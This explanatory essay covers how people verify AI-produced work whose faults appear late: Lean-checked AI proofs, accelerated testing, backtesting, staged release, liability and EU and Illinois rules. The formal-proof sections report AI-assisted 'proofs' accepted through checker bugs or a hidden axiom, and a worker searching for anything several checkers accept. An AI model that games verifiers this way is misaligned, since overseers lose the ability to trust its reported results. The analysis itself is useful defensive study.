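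OpenAI handled its next results differently. Inc. Russia reports that when the company claimed in late October to have disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain computations must take, three specialists agreed to coordinate the checking. Two of them, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, had helped to formulate the hypothesis in 1999. At the specialists' request, OpenAI published the proof and a Lean version at once so that others could also check it. This gives one important claim the kind of readers Wiles had, but it would be hard to do the same for 372 groups of results. Mathematicians at a meeting in London on 29 October still criticised AI companies for papers that are almost impossible for people to understand, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

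The October release could eventually supply some of the missing data on correction times. All 722 manuscripts appeared on one day, and OpenAI has promised to record corrections as new versions and keep the old ones public. Researchers could compare how quickly errors are found in papers with and without Lean proofs. They would also need to pay experts to read a random sample, because a paper with no recorded corrections may be correct or may not have been read.

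## Mathematical proofs checked by computer

A computer can check every step of a proof, even if no expert reads it, once someone has written the proof in a language the computer can process. Mathematicians call this translation formalisation, and they do it with programs called proof assistants. Most of the recent AI proofs use Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura began developing at Microsoft Research in 2013.

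### From definition to accepted proof

To illustrate what a proof is, The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* uses the fact that the sum of two even numbers is always even. A formal version has three written parts, followed by a check:

1. *Definition.* A whole number *n* is even if there is a whole number *k* with *n* = *k* + *k*.
2. *Formal statement.* For all *m* and *n*, if *m* and *n* are even, then *m* + *n* is even.
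3. *Proof.* Since *m* = *a* + *a* and *n* = *b* + *b* for some *a* and *b*, *m* + *n* = (*a* + *b*) + (*a* + *b*). So *a* + *b* is the *k* that the definition requires.
4. *Check.* A small program called the kernel confirms that each step follows from the definitions and the rules of logic.

Lean treats a proof as a kind of program. To prove that *m* + *n* is even, the program has to produce a number *k* with evidence that *k* + *k* equals the sum. Lean's kernel checks that it does, much as other programming tools reject code that produces text where a number belongs. The kernel checks only the finished proof, so an AI may find it by any method, including guessing, and the principal doesn't have to know anything about the worker.

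If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, given the definitions in use. This conclusion rests on three assumptions:

- *The axioms are consistent.* Lean proofs normally use three standard axioms. If these contradicted each other, Lean could prove anything, but few mathematicians worry about that.
- *The proof has no gaps and no extra axioms.* An author can leave a gap by writing "sorry" in place of a step, or can add an axiom. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, so both are easy to find.
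- *The kernel and the computer running it work correctly.*

The kernel itself has had bugs. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted it because of a bug in the kernel. Kiran Gopinathan traced and reported the bug on 28 July, and the developers had a fix an hour later, according to their account, which skybrian relayed in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

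Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes another false proof. Two ways of running the same piece of Lean code gave different answers, and the company's researchers could use that contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The kernel was not at fault. The proof relied on an extra axiom that treats the output of Lean's compiler as correct, and anyone who printed the list of axioms would have seen it.

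Mathematicians can also run a proof through several checkers written by different people. If each of three checkers had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of accepting a false proof, all three would accept it one time in a billion. But a worker that searches hard for anything the checkers accept may find a single proof that exploits a different bug in each. *The Lean Language Reference* (2026), written by Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, reports that Kumar demonstrated this by combining the July bug with an unrelated one in a separate checker called nanoda.

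A fault in a proof checker is a hidden defect in a tool that thousands of people rely on. Once the developers fix it, anyone can recheck all the old proofs in minutes or hours. A county that learns of a flawed drainage design cannot check its existing bridges that quickly.

### Kepler's conjecture and the referees' 99%

In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more space than the way greengrocers stack oranges, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998, with hundreds of pages of argument and a large amount of computer calculation. According to HeadTopics' *Bridging the Gap Between AI-Assisted Math and Human Verification*, twelve referees checked it for four years and could say only that they were 99% confident.

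Hales responded by starting a project called Flyspeck to formalise the whole proof, using two proof assistants older than Lean. It took eleven years and finished in 2014, sixteen years after the announcement. During the work, Hales and colleagues published a list of errors in the original proof, none of them fatal.

In 2014, formal checking was more reliable than refereeing but even slower, because people had to write the formal proofs. AI has since made the writing much faster. Kevin Buzzard had been leading a project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem since 2024. Anthropic's Claude agents formalised it in eleven days, writing 13 million lines of Lean, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

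In November 2026, mathematicians checked a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on the 20th that he and Claude had proved it. He published about 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note, but no conventional proof. The next day the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, certified the result in a joint statement, quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The program Nanoda checked the proof in under 28 minutes, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). At ten lines a minute, a person working 1,800 hours a year would need about 16 years to read the Lean code once.

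### Whether the formal statement means what people think

The kernel does not check whether a definition means what its author intended. Goldbach's conjecture, which is still open, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If a file defined a prime as any odd number, the conjecture would be trivial to prove, because every even *n* equals 1 + (*n* − 1). Lean would accept the proof, and only someone who read the definition would notice that it had nothing to do with Goldbach's question.

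The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case because Mathlib already contained a statement of it. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. The statement is short: apart from the negative even whole numbers, every number at which the zeta function equals zero has real part ½. People wrote and examined the statement before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit one.

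Yang–Mills theory was a harder case. Its equations describe three of the four known forces, and physicists' calculations with them agree very closely with experiments. But nobody had shown that the equations define a consistent mathematical object in four dimensions. There is a $1 million Millennium Prize for proving that the theory exists and has a "mass gap", which means roughly that it contains no massless particles.

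On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved that quantum Yang-Mills theory exists, but not that it has a mass gap. The company had finished the Lean version of the proof on 16 October. It left five physicists under David Gross to assess and release the proof. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported on 3 November that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements were the standard ones, and whether the formal version agreed with the written one.

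On 10 November they said they were satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

In a later statement dated 25 November, Douglas and colleagues explained how a valid proof could have misled people. OpenAI had offered one formal theorem as the test of its claim, but that theorem was "initially a bit too weak" to establish that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. The physicists wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. They also found that the submission did not properly credit the earlier work it built on. After criticism of the secrecy, they released all their remaining material from OpenAI the same day and marked each item as unassessed.

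Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, thinks the claim still goes too far. In *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), he complained that OpenAI's announcement did not explain what "existence" meant. After the Lean code came out, he argued that the result did not establish the kind of existence the prize requires. He cited a sentence in the official problem description, Jaffe and Witten's *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, that rules out proving existence by "compactness" alone. A proof must also use other techniques to establish properties of the theory, such as the mass gap.

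Compactness is a standard way to show that a limit exists without learning much about it. In the sequence 1, −1, 1, −1, ..., every term lies between −1 and 1, so some selection of the terms must settle to a limit. But one selection settles to 1 and another to −1, so knowing that a limit exists does not tell you which one it is. In physics, the terms are approximations to a theory on ever finer grids. Woit says OpenAI proved this weak kind of existence and did not separately establish the mass gap or anything comparable.

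Both sides may be largely right, because the physicists' tests concern whether the theory is Yang–Mills theory, while Woit's objection is about how much a proof must establish to count towards the prize. Arthur Jaffe, who wrote the problem description with Edward Witten, was one of the five physicists. Witten called the result a "very important milestone", according to Mint, but expected the mass gap to be a long way off. Checking the million lines with another program would not settle the dispute, since nobody involved seems to have found an invalid step.

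### How often statements are wrong

Researchers have only begun to count unfaithful formal statements, so it is hard to say how common they are. *Bridging the Gap Between AI-Assisted Math and Human Verification* describes how Martin Vechev and his team audited 29 AI-assisted proofs and found numerous mismatches between the Lean code and the accompanying paper. In some cases the code proved a different theorem. The article also reports that Buzzard found 38 cases in OpenAI's October 2026 release where the Lean code failed to state or prove the main theorem correctly.

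*EconCSLib* (2026), a library for formalising papers in economics and computer science, describes the same difficulty. It says the main bottleneck, and the most common source of errors, is confirming that the Lean statement matches the paper's. One subtle error is to assume in the Lean statement a claim that the proof was supposed to establish. Reviewers using the library see the two statements side by side, along with an AI's translation of the Lean back into ordinary notation. The AI translates without seeing the paper, so it can't copy what the author meant to write.

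*What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) presents LeanTrail, an AI tool that finds the Lean counterpart of each claim in a paper and assesses whether the two correspond. It was right about 92% of the time on 98 items that people had labelled. If its errors were independent, it would have about a 9% chance of getting every result right in a paper with 29 results. So it can direct a reader to likely problems, but a person still has to check the matches.

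A paper's author can check its statements faster than a stranger can. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) links each assumption of a Lean theorem to the matching phrase in the paper, so the author can confirm each one without reading the Lean proof. It separately marks assumptions that the paper leaves implicit. In a paper on neural causal models, the system proved 20 of 29 results and refuted two that could not be repaired. Neither was a main result, but the authors might otherwise have waited years for a reader to notice the errors.

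This works less well when an AI wrote the paper, because nobody may know what the original claim was supposed to mean.

### When the written proof is a different proof

Even if a formal statement is faithful, the written proof published with it may be wrong. The kernel never sees the written version.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show this with a short example. They asked a chatbot to turn a proof of the following claim into Lean:

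*x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 ≥ 0 whenever *x* ≥ −1.

The claim is true, because the left side equals (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and neither factor is negative when *x* ≥ −1. But the proof they supplied used (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 that gives −1, while the left side is 1, so the factorisation is wrong. It also would not prove the claim, because it can be negative. The chatbot found the correct factors and returned a valid Lean proof. A person who saw only that Lean had accepted the new proof might have concluded that the original argument was correct.

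Bastounis and colleagues found less obvious mismatches in a famous proof. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and another Millennium Prize problem is whether a smooth flow can break down. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that it can. The company then posted a paper and a Lean version of the proof, with the code in a public repository, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

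One mismatch is in a lemma, or intermediate result, about reversing a derivative. Let *F* be a smooth function of two variables that repeats in both directions, and let *G* be the function whose derivative in a certain fixed direction is *F*. The lemma limits the size of *G* and its first *m* derivatives in terms of the derivatives of *F*:

- in the paper, size of *G* up to order *m* ≤ constant × size of *F* up to order *m* + 4;
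- in Lean, size of *G* up to order *m* ≤ constant × size of *F* up to order *m* + 5.

The difference comes from how each proof adds up waves. Any such *F* is a sum of waves, each with a frequency *k*. If the derivatives of *F* up to order *s* are bounded, the waves shrink at least as fast as |*k*|^(−*s*). Reversing the derivative can enlarge a wave by a factor of up to about |*k*|, and taking *m* derivatives can enlarge it by about |*k*|^*m*. The total is therefore at most a constant times

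the sum over all *k* of |*k*|^(*m* + 1 − *s*).

In two dimensions, this sum is finite only if the exponent is below −2. The paper takes *s* = *m* + 4, which gives an exponent of −3, while the Lean proof takes *s* = *m* + 5, which gives −4. Both sums are finite, but the Lean lemma is weaker because it needs information about one more derivative.

The second mismatch they describe is larger and occurs in a bound involving pressure. The Lean version of the bound contains a quantity that the paper's version does not, and its proof uses a substantially different method.

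Neither example shows that the written proof is wrong. Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about its correctness, only about the translation. Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the Lean code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI told the newspaper that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

This kind of mismatch follows naturally from how the AI works. It revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it, using the written proof only as a guide. If the written proof contains an error, the AI can succeed only by departing from it. This process is enough for a principal who only wants to know whether the final theorem is true. But a mathematician who uses the paper's four-derivative lemma elsewhere is relying on a claim that no computer has checked.

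Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than Turing's problem of telling whether a program will stop. Their result rules out a method that works for every text but, as with Wentworth's examples, does not prevent an author from writing a particular paper clearly enough to translate. Checking a translation line by line still takes a long time, and Bastounis and colleagues published their first two mismatches four weeks after OpenAI's announcement.

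### Whether the theorem describes the world

Most delegated work is not pure mathematics. A theorem about a program, a bridge or a particle applies to a mathematical model of that thing, and the model can leave out the cause of a failure.

Software is the most promising case, since a program is already close to a mathematical object. Ten AI agents recently wrote a program called lean-zip, which compresses data, and proved it correct. The essay *who watches the watchers* examines what "verified as correct" means here. One of the main theorems is that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original:

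decompress(compress(*data*)) = *data*.

This is a strong guarantee for honest users, but the theorem does not cover files that the compressor never produced, and an attacker can send one. A later search found two faults outside what the proofs covered. One let an attacker make the program stop working, and it involved behavior that nobody had specified. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that runs finished programs. The proofs relied on this code working correctly. As with Heartbleed, ordinary use would have been unlikely to reveal the problem.

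A proof about a program normally assumes that memory returns whatever the program last stored there. But memory chips hold each bit as an electric charge, which can leak or change. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that repeatedly reading one row of memory cells can flip bits in adjacent rows. They caused such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested, and the oldest affected module dated from 2010. A proved program can therefore give a wrong answer on such a chip, even though the theorem about the program remains true.

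Engineers can add the newly discovered behaviour to the model and prove a better theorem, but they first have to discover it. In this case the wait was about four years from the first vulnerable modules. (A memory error could also affect the checking of a proof, but running the check on several machines makes that very unlikely to matter.)

A formal proof might have saved the I-35W bridge. If the engineers had needed to prove that the stress in every component stayed below its limit, they could not have finished the proof without calculating the stress in the gusset plates. This assumes the model included the plates, but any reasonable list of the bridge's parts would have included them. A proof about loads and steel thickness would not have helped the county with the bad drainage detail, because the proof's model would probably have left out salty meltwater.

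The Yang–Mills announcement raised a similar problem in physics. OpenAI also claimed a rigorous existence proof for a "unified completion" of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of known particles. Woit replied that the theory lacks a Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to explain why particles have mass. A proof that a theory is mathematically consistent doesn't show that it describes the particles that exist.

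### Using a theorem nobody understands

A user can rely on a theorem without understanding its proof. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld proved that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then for every *x* of at least 2,657,

|number of primes up to *x* − li(*x*)| < √*x* × ln *x* / (8π),

where li(*x*) is a standard estimate that a computer can work out quickly. For *x* = 10²⁰, the estimate is then off by at most about 18 billion out of 2.2 quintillion primes, or less than one part in 100 million. Before November 2026, this error limit depended on an unproved assumption for large *x*. Anyone can now use it, even without having read a line of Alpöge's code.

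A proof that nobody understands is harder to build on. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believed the Navier–Stokes proof but had learned little from it. James Maynard of Oxford found it very difficult to gain any understanding from the 166-page paper. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought it could help the field after serious rewriting. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* discusses an AI proof that extended its author's own work. He expected to be able to check the calculations in perhaps an afternoon, but he would still not know why anyone would have tried that approach or what else it could prove.

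In a joint letter in September 2026, twenty-five Fields Medal winners described solving problems as only a tool and a proxy for the real goal of understanding, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. A solved problem is an early sign, in the sense used in earlier sections. It used to be a good one, because a person could rarely solve a famous problem without developing ideas that others could use. An AI proof can provide the same sign with much less understanding, at least at first.

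The ideas may still come later. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that researchers are already trying to turn the Riemann proof into shorter explanations, and someone may find a much shorter proof. Their task is easier than Ilyashenko's was with Dulac's proof, because they can be almost certain that a correct argument exists. But a result's importance depends on what people later do with it, so no check at delivery can measure it. The Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it considers awarding a Millennium Prize.

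### How much of the delay disappears

Formal checking removes nearly all of the delay for one question and leaves much of it for the others.

| What the principal wants to know | What provides the evidence | Delay in the cases above |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement follow from the axioms? | Several independent checkers | Less than an hour on one checker, a day for full certification (Riemann) |
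| Is the statement faithful? | Experts who read the statement and definitions | A day with a ready-made statement (Riemann), about two weeks after the announcement (Yang–Mills) |
| Is the written proof correct too? | A line-by-line comparison or ordinary refereeing | Four weeks to the first published mismatches, and still unsettled (Navier–Stokes) |
| Does the theorem describe the real thing? | Tests and use | About four years (memory errors) |
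| Does the result matter? | What other people do with it | At least two years before a Millennium Prize |

Removing the delay for the first question is still very valuable, because people can then read the formal statement instead of the proof. The statement may be a few lines long when the proof runs to millions. Suppose an expert needs 40 hours to check a proof but two hours to check its statement and definitions. Five experts can then check the statement separately in a total of ten hours. If each has a 20% chance of missing a fault, and their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 times. Even if they tend to make the same mistakes, a short text gives them fewer places to overlook something. A single reader of the whole proof would spend four times as many hours and could easily miss more.

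The saving is even greater when the statement is written before the work begins. Experts can examine it once, and any number of workers, human or AI, can then try to prove it. Rejecting a failed or dishonest attempt takes the principal only computer time. The same is true of some software. For example, a one-line specification that decompression must undo compression applies to every future version of the program, however long the code becomes.

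How much a principal saves depends largely on whether the goal has a short statement in terms people already agree on. The Riemann hypothesis had such a statement, but for Yang–Mills theory, five physicists had to write new tests, and people still disagree about what the theorem establishes. For a bridge that should stand for 75 years, engineers can state and prove parts of the goal, such as a limit on stress under a given load, but they need another way to find out how salt will affect the bridge.

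## Rules that speed up the evidence or limit the damage

A county that wants to know how salt will affect a bridge can put a copy of the drainage detail in a cabinet and spray it with salt water for a few months. A rule requiring such tests would produce the evidence sooner. Other rules limit how much unproven work a principal accepts in the meantime, or ensure that someone is still accountable for the work when the evidence arrives.

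### Ageing a product in the laboratory

Accelerated life testing puts a product under harsher conditions than it will meet in use, then converts the hours it survives into a longer period of normal use. Many slow chemical changes, including some that ruin microchips, speed up with heat. For these, engineers use a formula named after the chemist Svante Arrhenius. Each hour of testing stands for

exp[(*E*/*k*) × (1/*T*_use − 1/*T*_stress)]

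hours of use. *E* is the activation energy, which measures how much energy the change needs to get started, and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 0.0000862 electronvolts (eV) per kelvin. Both temperatures are in kelvins, or degrees Celsius plus 273.15.

Suppose a chip runs at 55°C, engineers test it in an oven at 125°C, and the change that ruins it has an activation energy of 0.7 eV:

1. The temperatures are 328.15 and 398.15 kelvins, and the difference between 1/328.15 and 1/398.15 is about 0.000536.
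2. *E*/*k* is about 8,120.
3. Multiplying the two gives about 4.35, and exp(4.35) is about 78.

So 1,000 hours in the oven, or six weeks, stand for about 78,000 hours of use, which is nearly nine years.

The answer depends heavily on *E*. If the true value were 0.5 eV, the same six weeks would represent only two and a half years, and at 0.9 eV, about 31 years. Two examples by Maghsoodloo, of Auburn University, show how much *E* can vary between real cases. In one, *E* is 0.191 eV, and heating the product from 50°C to 200°C speeds up failure only about ninefold. In the other, a bond between two metals has an *E* of 0.90 eV. Ten samples at 100°C failed after 190 hours on average, which the formula converts to about 25 years at 25°C.

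Escobar and Meeker (2007) review similar models for other stresses, such as high voltage and light. All of these models need a known failure process. *A Statistical Perspective on Highly Accelerated Testing* accepts that breaking products under extreme stress helps find weaknesses. But it explains that using such a test to demonstrate reliability assumes that engineers have identified the dominant failure process and that the stress speeds it up. A chip that survives the oven may still fail from damp or vibration. Heat may also cause failures that would never happen in use, or hide one that would, as the overload tests on the Comet did.

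Even the salt cabinet is only a rough guide. According to the American standard for salt-spray testing, the test's results, taken alone, have seldom matched performance outdoors. The county could use the cabinet to compare two drainage details, but it shouldn't use the results to estimate service life.

Some software faults depend only on the date, so a team can test for them without waiting for that date to arrive. Many older programs store the time as a count of seconds since 1970, which will overflow on 19 January 2038. Anyone can expose this fault today by setting a test computer's clock forward, but only because someone has already worked out what will happen on that day.

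### Testing forecasts and reviews on the past

In backtesting, a principal tests a forecaster or reviewer on old cases whose results are already known. A county could give an AI the original drawings of 300 bridges from the 1990s, ask which details would corrode, and compare the answers with its inspection files. The county would learn in a day how well the AI predicts thirty years of corrosion.

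The test is misleading if the AI has already read the answers. Suppose an AI would judge 60% of the designs correctly from the drawings, but it had learned what happened to 30% of the bridges from its training data. It would score 30% + 0.7 × 60% = 72%, and the principal could not tell how much of that came from memory.

A principal can avoid this by asking only about events after the training data end, but this rules out long forecasts. If a model's data end in January 2026, a principal testing it that December can check forecasts only up to eleven months ahead. A clean test of five-year forecasts needs a model whose data ended at least five years ago. GPT-4, whose data mostly ended in September 2021, would qualify, but few principals would choose it for new work.

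Daniel Paleka and colleagues described further leaks in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025). For example, a search tool limited to old pages may still return material that someone updated later. The choice of questions can also reveal the answer, because people writing questions after the fact seldom ask whether an obscure bridge would collapse unless it did.

The county's own files are therefore better test material than famous failures, as long as nobody has put the files online. But human engineers made the old drawings, so a good score would show only that the AI can find the kinds of faults they leave. The AI's own designs may contain different faults.

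### Accepting less until the evidence arrives

Staged release gives new work to a few users first, and to more only if nothing goes wrong. If each user has a chance *h* of meeting a fault in a month, the chance that *n* users reveal it within *t* months is

1 − e^(−*h* × *n* × *t*).

If a program has a million users and a fault that affects one user in 10,000 each month, releasing it to 1% of users for a month has a 63% chance of revealing the fault and would affect one user on average. Releasing it to 10% of users for another month would almost certainly reveal the fault. Releasing it to everyone immediately would affect about 100 people in the first month.

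In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to all its customers at once. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed. The company then promised to send such updates in stages. The fault took effect within minutes, so an hour's trial on a few thousand machines would have caught it. But a release in two stages of a month each would not catch a fault that has no effect for five years.

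For slow faults, a principal can limit the unproven stock directly. Since the stock is *r* × *D*, keeping it below a cap means accepting no more than

cap / *D*

pieces a month. With a cap of 7,200 and a delay of 36 months, the limit is 200 a month. If AI workers offer 2,000, the principal has to turn away 1,800 or find evidence that arrives sooner.

The US aviation regulator has relaxed a safety limit as evidence accumulated. Until 1985, its rules generally kept twin-engine airliners within an hour's flight of an airport in case an engine failed. It then allowed two hours for aircraft types with a good service record, and from 1988 three hours for airlines with a year's experience of flying under the two-hour limit. In 1995 it allowed three hours for the Boeing 777 before the aircraft had carried any paying passengers, because Boeing had tested it intensively for that purpose. The regulator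 could accept tests in place of years of service partly because it already knew a lot about how jet engines fail.

A principal can also prefer choices that are easy to undo, such as keeping an old program ready to run or designing a bridge so that workers can replace its drainage. However, reversing a choice doesn't always repair the damage. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update in little over an hour, but technicians had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand. Reversal also becomes harder as other people build on the work.

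### What waiting costs, and who pays

Suppose a principal can accept 200 similar pieces of work now, or accept ten as a trial and the other 190 after three years. Each piece is worth $1,000 a month, and there is a 2% chance that all 200 share a serious fault that the trial would reveal.

- Holding back 190 pieces for 36 months costs 190 × 36 × $1,000 = $6.84 million.
- It keeps an average of 0.02 × 190 = 3.8 faulty pieces out of use.
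- Waiting is worthwhile if each faulty piece would do more than $6.84 million / 3.8 = $1.8 million of harm.

A faulty bridge could easily do that much harm, unlike most faulty spreadsheets. The result also depends on the pieces sharing a fault. If each had an independent 2% chance of being faulty, we would learn almost nothing from the ten trial pieces about which of the other 190 to reject. So trials are particularly useful for AI work if copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

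This calculation treats all losses as money that later gains can replace. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that an irreversible choice should meet a higher standard when waiting would bring new information, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. The standard should be higher still for a principal when the choice could lead to disaster.

Waiting and faults often harm different people. Drivers who go without a new bridge for three years lose time every day, but they may never blame the county. If the bridge collapses, everyone will know who approved it, so officials may wait too long before approving one. A company that sells faulty work and leaves the harm to others has the opposite incentive, which is to wait too little.

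### Keeping someone answerable

Liability doesn't require the principal to wait. Like deferred pay, it makes the worker's final earnings depend on late results, but the worker is paid first and may have to give some of the money back.

Under the French Civil Code, builders are liable for ten years after the owner accepts a building if a defect threatens its solidity or makes it unfit for its purpose. The owner doesn't have to prove that the builder was careless. Since a 1978 law, builders have generally had to insure this liability, and the cover lasts the full ten years even if the firm closes. Owners also generally have to buy a policy that pays for repairs before the insurers settle who is to blame, which spares owners much of the delay in tracing the cause. Road bridges are exempt from the compulsory insurance, although their builders are still liable.

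Most US states protect builders with a statute of repose, a time limit on claims that usually runs from completion, even if no one has discovered a fault. An ordinary limitation period often starts only when the owner discovers the fault. Repose limits range from about four years to well over ten. Their defenders argue that after so long the records are gone, witnesses have died, and poor maintenance is hard to tell from poor design. After the I-35W bridge collapsed, Minnesota could pursue the designers' successor only because its legislature had passed a law reviving the expired claim.

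A ten-year liability period would cover most faults that surface as quickly as software security flaws, but it would not have helped the county whose bridge showed rust in year 14. A longer period would cover more faults, though builders would have to pay to insure against older, less certain claims and would pass the cost on to owners.

Drug regulators have tried to accept drugs early while still requiring the final evidence. Since 1992, after pressure from people with HIV who could not wait for long trials, the US regulator has been able to approve a drug for a serious disease if it improves an early sign that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company must then run a follow-up trial. This trial is very important because, as the arrhythmia trial showed, a drug can improve the early sign and still kill patients.

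Companies have often been late. In 2022, the US health department's inspector general counted 104 of these approvals with unfinished follow-up trials, and 35 of them had missed at least one planned completion date. Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff examined cancer drugs in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (2024). They followed 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017 for more than five years:

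| Outcome | Approvals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Converted to full approval | 29 | 63% |
| Withdrawn | 10 | 22% |
| Still waiting | 7 | 15% |
| Shown to lengthen or improve patients' lives | 20 | 43% |

The last row overlaps with the others. Some drugs gained full approval because they had improved another early sign.

Even a clear negative result can take years to have an effect. In 2011, the regulator approved Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth. In 2019, a follow-up trial with about 1,700 women found no benefit, but the regulator did not withdraw the approval until 2023. The seller has little reason to hurry, because it can keep selling the drug while the question is open. A US law passed in late 2022 lets the regulator require the follow-up trial to be under way before it approves a drug. A stricter rule could end approval automatically if the evidence doesn't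 arrive by a fixed date, but patients might then lose a good drug because a trial recruited slowly.

### The EU rules and a fault that takes five years

Suppose a European water company installs an AI system in January 2028 to control the pressure in its pipes and prevent bursts. The system keeps the average pressure safe but changes the pressure so often that the pipes slowly crack. The company replaces the system in January 2030, and the pipes begin to burst in January 2033.

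The EU AI Act would probably class this system as high-risk, because it protects a water supply. The rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved that date to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring and water supply, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts. Lawmakers explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

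Holistic AI's *Article 113* sets out the amended timetable. The duties to monitor systems and report incidents still start in August 2026, but they cover only high-risk systems. The rules that define those systems start on later dates, so the duties probably have little effect before then.

The amendment also exempts many systems already in use. If the supplier had first sold this system in November 2027, it could keep selling identical copies without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changed the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

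Once the rules apply, the European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse data on how high-risk systems perform "throughout their lifetime". It doesn't specify whether a lifetime includes the years after the last customer has switched the system off. A monitoring plan that recorded only average pressure would show nothing wrong during the system's two years of use. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on these plans, and it could ask providers to list slow kinds of damage and explain how they would look for them.

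Incident reports would help only after the pipes burst. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider must normally report a serious incident within 15 days, or within ten if someone has died and two in certain very serious or widespread cases. These deadlines all run from the day the provider or user becomes aware of the incident, so they shorten only the time between noticing harm and telling the authorities, which was already the shortest part of the five years. They may even give a provider a reason not to look for incidents, which makes the separate monitoring duty important. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* also criticises the Act for being vague about when an incident is serious enough to report.

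The water company would still have to suspect a system it had removed three years earlier. If it did, the supplier would have to investigate, and would have to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that might affect the findings. This requirement protects the evidence only if the supplier has kept the system.

The record-keeping rules would preserve some of the evidence. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically (European Commission, *Article 12*). These records must be kept for at least six months, and for a period that suits the system's purpose (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Technical documents must remain available for ten years after the system goes on the market (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*). Investigators in 2033 could therefore read how the supplier had designed the system, but they could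 not see how it had changed the pressure in the pipes unless someone had chosen to keep the logs for longer.

Regulators might also run out of time to impose a penalty. Where the EU's AI Office supervises a system directly, it has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. If the infringement ended when the supplier withdrew the system in January 2030, the Office would have until January 2035, two years after the first burst pipe, to find the cause and finish the case.

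Suppose the water company had instead asked an AI model to write an ordinary control program, and the program had the same fault. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems would probably not apply to the program, because the Act mainly regulates AI systems and the finished program contains no AI. Most of the delegated work in earlier sections is similar, since a drawing, program or proof stays in use after the AI has finished with it.

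Another EU law, the new Product Liability Directive, may be more useful here. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A person whose home floods can claim against the maker of defective software for up to ten years after the software went on the market, or 25 years for some injuries that are slow to appear. The claim doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI wrote the code. But the directive doesn't cover the water company's own losses, and the resident would still need evidence that the software was defective and caused the damage.

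### The Illinois and New York laws

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest duties are for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, which must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee may not depend on the findings. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this a significant step beyond the California and New York laws.

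The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the Act and its own published safety framework, including its methods for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The audit does not require anyone to check how work the model did five years earlier turned out.

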